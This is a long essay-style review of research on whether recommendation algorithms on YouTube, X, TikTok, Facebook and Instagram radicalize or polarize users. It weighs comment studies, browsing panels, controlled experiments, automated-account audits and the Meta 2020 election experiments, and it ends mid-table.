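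In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call Tufekci's article one of the clearest statements of the case. They point out that it claims both that YouTube shows people more and more extreme videos and that the videos change their opinions and behavior. The Journal's test supported only the first claim. Cain's story supports the second, but he is one person on a platform with about two billion users.

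In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and less harmful misinformation, such as claims that the earth is flat. Fortune (2019) linked the announcement to a BuzzFeed investigation, which had found YouTube still suggesting conspiracy videos and content from hate groups after ordinary news searches. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported more than 30 changes to its recommendations since January and a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching such content when YouTube recommended it from channels they didn't subscribe to.

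That figure comes from the company, and it leaves out views that came from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites. But if it is roughly right, anyone who studied YouTube after 2019 was studying a different recommender from the one described in the press accounts.

### Following commenters from channel to channel

Outsiders can't see who watched a YouTube video, but they can see who commented on it, so *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) used 72 million comments from 349 channels. It sorted 281 of these channels into three groups. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The Alt-lite deny being white supremacists but entertain white supremacist ideas, and the Alt-right promote ideas such as a white ethnostate.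 The other 68 channels, from established media, served as a comparison.

Ribeiro and colleagues identified everyone who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in a given period, then checked whether the same accounts commented on Alt-right videos in later years. The 2017 cohort had 1.25 million people. Of those the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12 percent (more than 60,000 people) had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5 percent of people who had commented only on the media channels.

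The 12 percent figure leaves out more than half of the original 1.25 million users, who no longer appeared in the data. The 60,000 who moved make up only about 5 percent of the full cohort, and about two-thirds of them had commented on just one or two Alt-right videos. They probably weren't commenting to argue, since only 5 of 900 comments that the researchers checked by hand criticized the video.

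Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels. No more than 6 percent had started out commenting only on media channels.

The comments show that people moved to Alt-right channels, but not what led them there. A viewer could have found an Alt-right channel through a recommendation, a search, a link on another site or a guest appearance, since hosts in these circles often appeared on each other's shows. Alt-right channels had also published only about a fifth of their videos before 2016, so someone who already wanted such videos in 2013 would have had far fewer to comment on.

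The method also could not show people leaving the Alt-right for something milder, because every cohort starts with no Alt-right comments and its Alt-right share can only go up from there.

Ribeiro and colleagues did examine recommendations, but only those that YouTube showed to logged-out visitors between May and July 2019, after the change. They simulated a visitor who starts at an Alt-lite channel and follows five recommendations at random. The visitor came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25 when following the channels suggested on channel pages, and about one time in 2,000 when following recommended videos, which matter much more on YouTube. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that tests without a watch history probably understate the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues write that their work gives little insight into why people moved.

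### An audience that was already there

The political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, explain the same growth by supply and demand. On the supply side, one person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour. Fans can pay creators directly through monthly donations or paid live-chat messages, so creators can make a living from a small, devoted audience. On the demand side, they point to people who are socially isolated, out of work or distrustful of the mainstream media, many of whom would rather watch than read. They think much of this audience may have held far-right sympathies before there was much far-right video.

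In this account, recommendations still matter because they help obscure channels reach the people who want them. But those viewers already wanted such content, as in the explanation of Dana's viewing in which the platform's model of her improved while her tastes didn't change.

Their main evidence is that views of the most extreme channels had been falling since mid-2017, about a year and a half before YouTube announced its change. If the old recommender was steadily pushing people to the far right, it's odd that those views fell while it was still running.

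In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019), Ribeiro replied to an early version of the argument. YouTube had banned several of the biggest Alt-right channels, including the first, third and fifth most viewed, so the decline might partly reflect missing videos and an audience that had left for other sites. Ribeiro also argued that an existing audience can't explain why people kept moving from milder channels to extreme ones. Ribeiro accepted that the comment study had not shown an effect of the algorithm, but added that this didn't prove there was none.

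The point about bans is good, but the one about migration is weaker. Someone who already held extreme views in 2014 might have watched Alt-lite channels because they were the closest to their views at the time, then switched when closer ones appeared. Their comment history would look the same as that of someone whose views had changed. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what people believed before they started watching.

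### What people watched, and how they got there

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records instead of comments. The measurement company Nielsen tracks the desktop browsing of a nationally representative panel, and 309,813 panelists visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. Three of those four years came before YouTube's change, so this is the best viewing record of the period that the press accounts describe.

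The far-right audience was small. In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched any far-right video, and such videos dominated the YouTube news viewing of about 0.05 percent of users. That group shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. This could mean that the remaining viewers became more committed, that the videos got better at holding attention, or that casual viewers left.

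Unlike the comment study, these records show viewers moving both toward and away from far-right channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the label "anti-woke" for a group of channels that oppose progressive causes, including much of the Intellectual Dark Web. From one month to the next, 2 percent of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right group, while 6 percent of the far-right audience moved to the anti-woke group. The anti-woke audience was larger, so the numbers of people moving each way were closer than the percentages.

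Hosseinmardi and colleagues also checked which page people had open just before each video. For far-right videos, it was another YouTube video 36 percent of the time, the YouTube homepage 8 percent of the time and an outside site 41 percent of the time. Video pages and the homepage both show recommendations, so recommendations could account for up to about 44 percent of these views, or somewhat more if people switched between browser tabs. The equivalent figures are 51 percent for mainstream left-leaning videos and 41 percent for centrist ones, so far-right videos didn't depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

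Another test measured where far-right videos appeared within long sessions. They were slightly more common near the beginning, whereas they should be more common toward the end if each recommendation is a bit more extreme than the last. This is decent evidence against escalation within one sitting, but the test can't detect a change that builds over months, and it leaves out most sessions, since 80 percent consisted of a single video.

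Far-right viewers on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues read this as a sign that people bring their preferences to YouTube. That's plausible, but someone whose politics YouTube had durably changed would visit far-right sites too.

### Subscribers with old resentments

The Nielsen records don't include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses data that do, from 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension. The extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside each one from July to December 2020. Many participants had also answered questions about race and gender in a national survey in late 2018.

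Chen and colleagues used lists of "extremist" channels, such as those run by white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The most prominent alternative channel was Joe Rogan's, so the label covers some very popular entertainment. About 15 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel.

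Most people who watched extremist channels watched very little. Only 0.6 percent of participants, equivalent to about seven people in this sample, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on these channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of the views of extremist channel videos, and roughly half of the views followed a visit to a site other than YouTube.

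Chen and colleagues counted "rabbit holes" by starting with every case in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then adding conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
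| The person didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 percent of participants reached an extremist video in a way that met all four conditions, but on a platform of YouTube's size, 1 percent of users in five months is a lot of people. Following one such recommendation hardly amounts to radicalization, since the person may have closed the video in disgust.

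The 2018 survey is the closest thing to a measure of what people believed beforehand. People who scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 watched far more of these channels in 2020. With other traits held at typical values, the model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. For extremist videos, the predictions are 0.08 and 51 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after controlling for hostile sexism, and the two were so closely correlated that they are hard to separate.

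This fits Munger and Phillips's account well, since the resentment was there before the viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded. But some of the people surveyed may have picked up their resentment, and their subscriptions, from the old recommender's suggestions. They could have been using it for years before the survey in November and December 2018. In the 2020 viewing records, they would look the same as people who had sought out the channels on their own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim.

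The participants' resentment scores were also very stable between 2018 and 2020, with a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. But most of the sample never watched an extremist video, so these correlations are almost no evidence about whether YouTube changed the few who watched for hours.

### Changing the recommendations on purpose

Browsing records can't separate a recommender's effects from its users' tastes. Liu and colleagues therefore built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and controlled the recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, the first on gun control and the others on the minimum wage.

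In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and came back a week later to watch videos. After an opening video, each person saw four recommendations, picked one, watched it and saw four more, for up to five videos. The researchers randomly assigned people to a balanced or a slanted recommender. The balanced one offered two videos that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while the slanted one offered three that agreed and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates got either side at random. Participants answered questions about their opinions again immediately after watching.

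The recommender affected what people watched. With the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often.

That doesn't show any change in what they wanted, because random clicking would produce a difference at least as large. If someone clicks at random on the slanted site, the first pick matches the opening video's side 75 percent of the time. Each later set of recommendations depends on the previous pick, so the second pick matches 62.5 percent of the time, the third about 56 percent and the fourth about 53 percent. The average is about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent on the balanced site. This difference of about 12 points is as large as the one among conservatives and twice the one among liberals. People did prefer their own side, by 4 to 5 points more than chance, but they did so with both recommenders.

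Slanted recommendations barely changed people's opinions, which Liu and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the differences between the slanted and balanced groups were indistinguishable from zero, although the first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.02 to 0.04. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.03 is about what you'd get if one person in eight moved one step on every five-point question. Slanted recommendations had no detectable effect on trust in the media or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one.

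Slanted recommendations had much larger effects on viewing time in some cases. In the third experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted, compared with an average visit of 23 minutes. In the gun control experiment, moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. Slanted recommendations could therefore lengthen or shorten viewing, depending on whether people liked the first video.

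One result suggests the experiment could have detected persuasion if there had been more of it. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. There was no clear difference among moderates with balanced recommendations. The slanted feed may have reinforced the first video's influence by recommending similar videos, though direct comparisons between the two feeds give this idea little support.

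The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea more directly. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating series had no detectable effect on opinions beyond that of the steady series. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new, but people can take in information from a video without changing their minds.

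Some evidence from YouTube supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Ribeiro has also moved toward this view. After working on a later study that used automated accounts, he said that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do (Brown 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

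### Rare viewers, long exposure and the years before 2019

None of this rules out a large effect on a few people. Suppose one person in a thousand is susceptible, and slanted recommendations would move that person halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale. The average opinion would shift by 0.0005 of the scale, far too little for their experiments to detect. Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited people with high levels of resentment and still ended up with the equivalent of only seven heavy viewers of extremist channels.

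The experiments also avoided the content that worried people most. Liu and colleagues ruled out white nationalism and vaccine skepticism on ethical grounds, and chose two issues on which many Americans already had an opinion. Viewers may be easier to persuade about an obscure conspiracy theory they have never thought about.

Someone who watches YouTube for an hour a day for three years gets nearly 3,000 times as much exposure as Liu and colleagues' participants, who got 23 minutes. Small effects might add up over that time, or each might fade before the next one occurs. Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research. They reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and some experiments that short do change opinions.

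The experiments don't show whether any change in opinion lasted. According to an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Baum and colleagues' *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), the first two experiments included another survey a week after the viewing session, but the researchers didn't analyze it because they had found no substantial effect to follow up. The third experiment, the only one in which the slanted recommender shifted opinions, had no such survey.

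The hardest gap to fill is the period before 2019. Liu and colleagues partly address this gap by making their recommender more slanted than the current one, but they don't recreate the recommender of 2016. The available records from that period are comments, view counts and Nielsen's browsing data. None of them shows which recommendations individual viewers saw or what those viewers believed before they began watching. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that fully reconstructing users' decisions would require data from both the platform and a panel. Even with YouTube's old logs, researchers still wouldn't know what those viewers believed, because they can't go back to 2015 and survey them.

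## Automated test accounts: what they show about recommendations and cannot show about people

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open automated accounts that follow a script exactly, and record what the platform currently recommends to those accounts. Researchers can use the accounts to play the kinds of videos that Liu and colleagues ruled out for human volunteers on ethical grounds. But a script has no tastes or opinions, so an audit can't show whether recommendations change those of real users.

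### A hundred thousand accounts on YouTube

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 of these accounts. They assigned each account to one of five political categories, from very left to very right. To give it a viewing history, they first had it watch 100 random videos from its category for 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total.

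Each account then opened the YouTube homepage and recorded the suggestions. Next it played a random video from all the training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps, as autoplay does when a viewer doesn't choose the next video.

To score the videos, Haroon and colleagues looked at who had shared them on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed, and calculated

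slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The slant score runs from −1 to +1. If the people who shared a video followed 40 of the right-wing accounts and 10 of the left-wing ones, its score is 0.6, just enough to count as very right. The score describes a video's audience, so a mild video can get an extreme score if mostly extreme people share it.

The last step was to compare what the different accounts received.

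| | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Top homepage video is from the account's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First eight homepage videos are from its own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| Top homepage video is from the opposite extreme | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Share of own-category videos after 20 steps, compared with the start | About the same | 37% higher |
| Average slant of own-category videos, start to end of the trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | +0.77 to +0.79 |

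YouTube clearly matched its recommendations to an account's history, and did so more closely for accounts on the right. Most of the 37 percent rise probably came from YouTube returning to that history after an unrelated video, rather than from a rabbit hole in which each video leads to a more extreme one. Every trail began with a random video, whatever the account had watched before. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos jumped to 1.7 times its starting level at the first recommendation, and by the twentieth it was lower than at the first.

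The videos themselves hardly became more extreme. An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", but the published version calls the shifts too small to have much effect on democracy.

Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of channels that other researchers had labeled extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then fell. About 36 percent of accounts came across at least one. This is consistent with their small share of recommendations, since a 2 percent chance at each of 20 independent steps would give a third of accounts at least one such recommendation.

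The left-right asymmetry is harder to interpret. Among accounts trained on centrist videos, 44 percent of top homepage recommendations were right or very right and only 30 percent were centrist. Haroon and colleagues take this as a sign of right-wing bias in the algorithm, but it could also reflect which political videos were available and popular at the time. Another research team's YouTube audit, published in 2023, found a left-leaning skew in the United States, as the team notes in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Because the two audits found opposite skews, neither skew can safely be treated as a fixed property of YouTube.

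### Exposure multiplied by response

To get from an audit to a claim about people, you need one more quantity:

change in a person = exposure × response

Exposure is how many more videos of some kind one feed shows a person than another feed would. Response is how much each extra video changes what she wants or believes. Suppose a feed shows her 200 extra far-right videos in a year. If each one moves her opinion 0.0005 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, she ends the year 0.1 further right. If she scrolls past them all, her opinion doesn't move, and if they disgust her, it may move left. An audit of her feed would give the same result in all three cases because it measures only exposure.

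An audit with automated accounts estimates what users are shown, but a script determines how the accounts respond. A real person's response depends on whether she watches a recommended video and how watching it affects her. Haroon and colleagues had their accounts watch every up-next recommendation, and they say they have no data on what real users click or how their attitudes respond.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that the rule for choosing videos can reverse an audit's conclusion. Its 600 simulated users choose among 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, and the recommender suggests items that similar users have consumed. When users pick at random from the 20 recommended items, the far-right share of recommendations for those who start with a far-right item grows from roughly 13 percent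 to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users pick according to their tastes, they choose far-left and far-right items less often, on average, than they would if they picked from the whole catalog without a recommender.

The algorithm is the same in both versions. Extreme items are chosen less often in the second because they are niche, and most users offered one would prefer something else. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same would be true of a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry. They conclude that audits can reveal little about how common radicalization is unless the scripts choose videos the way people do. Tastes in the simulation never change, though, so it cannot show what watching does to people.

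Multiplying average exposure by average response can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 1 percent of users get 100 extra videos each and move by 0.01 per video, while everyone else gets one extra video and doesn't react. Average exposure is about 2 videos and the average response is 0.0001 per video, so their product is 0.0002. The true average change is 0.01, about 50 times as large, because the people who see the most also react the most. Haroon and colleagues expect the most harmful effects among people who are already susceptible. If they're right, an audit of typical accounts combined with a survey experiment on typical people could miss most of the effect.

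### Bots that replay real histories

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study of X timelines, notes that researchers can control how automated accounts behave, but that their findings may not hold for real users. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* by having bots copy what real people had watched.

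The histories came from Nielsen's panel of American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers chose 125 of them, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist videos and 93 from the small group that watched the most far-right news. For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

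One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the others followed only recommendations. One of these chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and the last chose a random video from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers ran most of these comparisons more than once, for a total of 1,304 bot trajectories. They chose the histories using only the first 60 videos, so what people watched afterward didn't affect the selection.

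On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the matching users. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. The gap didn't change over the next 60 videos, so the recommendations showed no sign of growing steadily more extreme. The results were very similar when the researchers also subscribed the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers to those viewers' three most-visited channels.

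The apparent conflict with Haroon and colleagues comes from the two studies' different baselines. A very-right account gets more very-right videos than a centrist account does, but fewer than it watched in training, when every video was very right. The same recommender can therefore look partisan compared with the average user's feed but moderate compared with what a committed partisan watches.

Even with better bots, the comparison wouldn't show what the real users would have watched without a recommender, because the users whose behavior the bot copies had recommendations too. If a viewer finds everything in the sidebar and always clicks the most partisan of its 30 suggestions, a bot that clicks at random will watch less partisan videos than she did, and researchers will attribute the difference to her preferences. She did choose those videos, but she might never have found them without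 the sidebar.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested what happens when a far-right viewer's habits change. Their bots replayed either 30 or 120 videos from a heavy far-right viewer's history, then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content.

Within about 30 videos, the sidebar's recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a moderate viewer. Whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand made little difference. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Its average slant reached the moderate range after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions were still appearing after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with the longer history.

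A person who loses interest in far-right videos can get rid of most of the recommendations by watching other things, which is decent evidence against the idea that YouTube keeps pulling people back. But only YouTube's model of the viewer changed in this test. The bots switched to moderate videos because they were scripted to, and someone who still wants far-right videos won't watch 30 moderate ones in a row. The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they can't rule out that YouTube would react differently at normal speed.

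### Is the preference intrinsic?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as the partisanship of what the user watched minus that of what the recommendation-following bot watched. They call a positive gap an "intrinsic preference" for partisan content, and elsewhere describe users' preferences as "exogenous", meaning they come from outside the system.

The subtraction can't show where a preference came from. YouTube's earlier recommendations may have helped produce it, as with Chen and colleagues' resentful subscribers, and the bots copy the resulting viewing history.

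Hosseinmardi and colleagues only partly address the possibility that earlier recommendations shaped the viewing histories, and they don't list it among their limitations. They acknowledge in their introduction that preferences and platform design influence each other in a feedback loop, and they limit their conclusions to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes because nobody can recreate the earlier system. That is enough to defend a claim about how the recommender responded to a given history in early 2023, when they ran the bots, but not to call the preference intrinsic.

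The study comes closest to the issue in its analysis of bursts of far-right viewing. For some users, several of the last six videos before the bots' paths split were far-right. These users went on to watch more partisan content than bots that had seen the same burst and then followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in the user's preferences, and that the recommender doesn't respond to it with many similar videos. The bot results support the second conclusion, but they don't show what set off each burst, which could have been a recommendation.

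### What feeds offer and how fast they adapt

Audits with automated accounts don't need human responses to answer questions about the feed itself. They can establish which content a platform makes available to a given kind of account, how much it amplifies that content compared with a stated baseline, and how fast it adapts when the account's behavior changes.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) collected 9.79 million posts from X over six weeks around the 2024 US election for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*. They used 120 accounts, divided equally into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups. Each partisan account followed ten news outlets and four political figures or party groups, while the neutral accounts followed nobody. The accounts never clicked, liked or replied, because Ye and colleagues wanted to measure the recommendations without a feedback loop.

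More than half of the posts shown to the partisan and balanced accounts came from people they didn't follow. Among these strangers, X gave left-leaning accounts more left-wing voices and right-leaning accounts more right-wing ones. Ye and colleagues measured amplification as

(E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1

where E is an author's appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight on posts near the top of the feed. An author with a score of 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds has an amplification of 50 percent, and the most amplified authors on each side exceeded that. The added 1s keep rare authors from producing huge ratios, so the raw difference in this example is larger, at 100 percent.

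The neutral accounts had given X no political signal, yet among the 20 authors it recommended to them most, right-leaning authors got 30 percent of the exposure and left-leaning authors got 13 percent. New users were therefore likely to see partisan content before they had shown any interest in it.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest audit of TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok's "For You" feed served. Neutral accounts skipped the first day's training. According to the essay about the project, only 323 of 567 attempted runs were usable, because phones lost their connections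 and TikTok detected some of the automated accounts.

The usable runs produced more than 280,000 recommendations. About a quarter had transcripts, which three language models classified by majority vote. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 percent more content favorable to their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, and Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5 percent more content favorable to the other side. Most of the second difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 percent of the partisan videos shown to Democratic-trained accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 percent of those shown to Republican-trained accounts.

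Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what the feeds would look like if likes, comments, follower counts and similar measures drove the recommendations. None produced a skew as large as the real one, which the researchers can't explain. One possible cause is the material used to train the test accounts, because 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders while the Republican ones leaned toward independent creators. The researchers also state that they measured exposure, not attitudes, and only for new accounts.

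*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly TikTok responds to an interest, using bots assigned to either gaming or food. A language model read each video's description and hashtags, and if the video matched the bot's interest, the bot watched it again, liked it and followed its creator. TikTok began recommending noticeably more gaming videos after an average of 66 videos, and more food videos after an average of 140. Gaming eventually made up 67 percent of what the gaming bots saw, and food made up 52 percent of what the food bots saw. The feeds that amplified an interest most also introduced fewer new hashtags.

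These speeds depend on how strongly the script signals an interest. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos didn't get a meaningfully political feed, although watching alone had been enough for Ibrahim and colleagues. Results also depend on when the audit is run. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and Skurla, 2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that one-off results often held only in the short term. An audit's numbers are best read as measurements of how one platform responded to one script in one period.

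In the 2024 TikTok study, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained each week's new accounts on almost the same set of channels. Between April and November, the Republican accounts' feeds still became more Republican and the Democratic accounts' feeds more Democratic. Since the automated users themselves could not change, TikTok may have altered something, or its other users may have grown more partisan as the election approached.

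## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election experiments

In fall 2020, academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the live feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Americans for up to three months and surveyed them before and after the presidential election. Unlike studies that use automated accounts, these experiments could measure changes in people's opinions. They also ran far longer than the study by Liu and colleagues, whose volunteers spent only 23 minutes on an imitation of YouTube. The team published five experiments between 2023 and 2025 and a sixth in 2026.

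### Who ran the experiments, and what Meta could veto

Meta's researchers started the project in early 2020, when they approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics. According to the team's announcement, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and it could not censor findings. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plans and the text. They registered those plans before they had any data, which left little room to look for flattering results afterward.

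Meta changed the feeds, paid for the research, and collected the data with NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. The academics took no payment for the project, but *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) discloses that nine of its academic authors had other financial ties to Meta, such as grants or fees.

Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of their feeds. People who agreed answered surveys and shared data about their activity, and they could withdraw at any time. Only 1.3 percent of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw one set of invitations consented, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Participants used Facebook far more than the average American user, so the researchers weighted the attitude results to resemble the wider user population.

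### Three changes to the feed

Three of the experiments ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chronological feed on some Facebook and Instagram users. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested removing all posts reshared by friends, groups or pages from the Facebook feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested moving posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages lower in the Facebook feed. The researchers demoted all posts from those sources, including nonpolitical ones, because people pick up political cues from those too.

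Each change altered what people saw on Facebook, and two of them altered how long people stayed.

| | Normal feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Daily time, compared with the average US monthly user | 73% more | 37% more | 64% more | No significant change from normal feed |

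The figures for the normal feed are identical in all three papers, which suggests the experiments shared a comparison group. If so, anything odd about that group would affect all three results.

People with the chronological feed spent about 21 percent less time on Facebook than people with the normal one (1.37 divided by 1.73). They saw 15 percent more political content, 43 percent less uncivil content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, meaning sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught posting falsehoods at least twice. On both platforms, the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization (how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy) or other key attitudes, although Guess and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce polarization.

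Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 percent. Here too, Guess and colleagues had expected less polarization but found no significant change in any political attitude they measured.

Nyhan and colleagues report the small effects on attitudes in the most detail. Their study had 23,377 participants. On a typical day, someone in the comparison group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources and someone in the treated group saw 92, a difference of more than 4,500 posts per person over three months. On seven of the eight main attitude measures, the estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the normal spread of a measure among people. An additional analysis of those seven measures ruled out effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction.

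The eighth measure, how consistently people favored their own side's candidates, rose by 0.056 SD, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. If the increase is more than noise, seeing less from their own side made people slightly more partisan, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts. After correction for the number of tests, neither this result nor any of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as strong partisans, was statistically significant.

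Treated users also engaged with like-minded posts at a higher rate when they saw them. In terms of Dana's feed, *q* fell and *a* rose. The like-minded posts that still appeared after the demotion were probably the ones that Facebook's model predicted each user would like best, so the higher rate may not show that people kept a taste the feed no longer served.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of an effect. Political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and Facebook is only one of the places where Americans hear about politics. Persuasion is also hard, particularly in the last weeks of a bitter presidential race. Finally, they only reduced like-minded content, because they had ethical concerns about increasing it, so an increase might still polarize people.

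### Losing the ads, or the whole account

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in their study for the six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates, among Democrats or Republicans. This is less surprising given that most presidential ads targeted the candidate's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money.

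In the most drastic experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. The study had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. They paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week, so the two groups differed by about five weeks of deactivation. Some people did not comply, but the six-week group still used the platforms on about 83 percent fewer days than the others did.

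These estimates are for staying off the platform entirely, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to −0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Overall political knowledge | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | Near zero (−0.028 to 0.050) |
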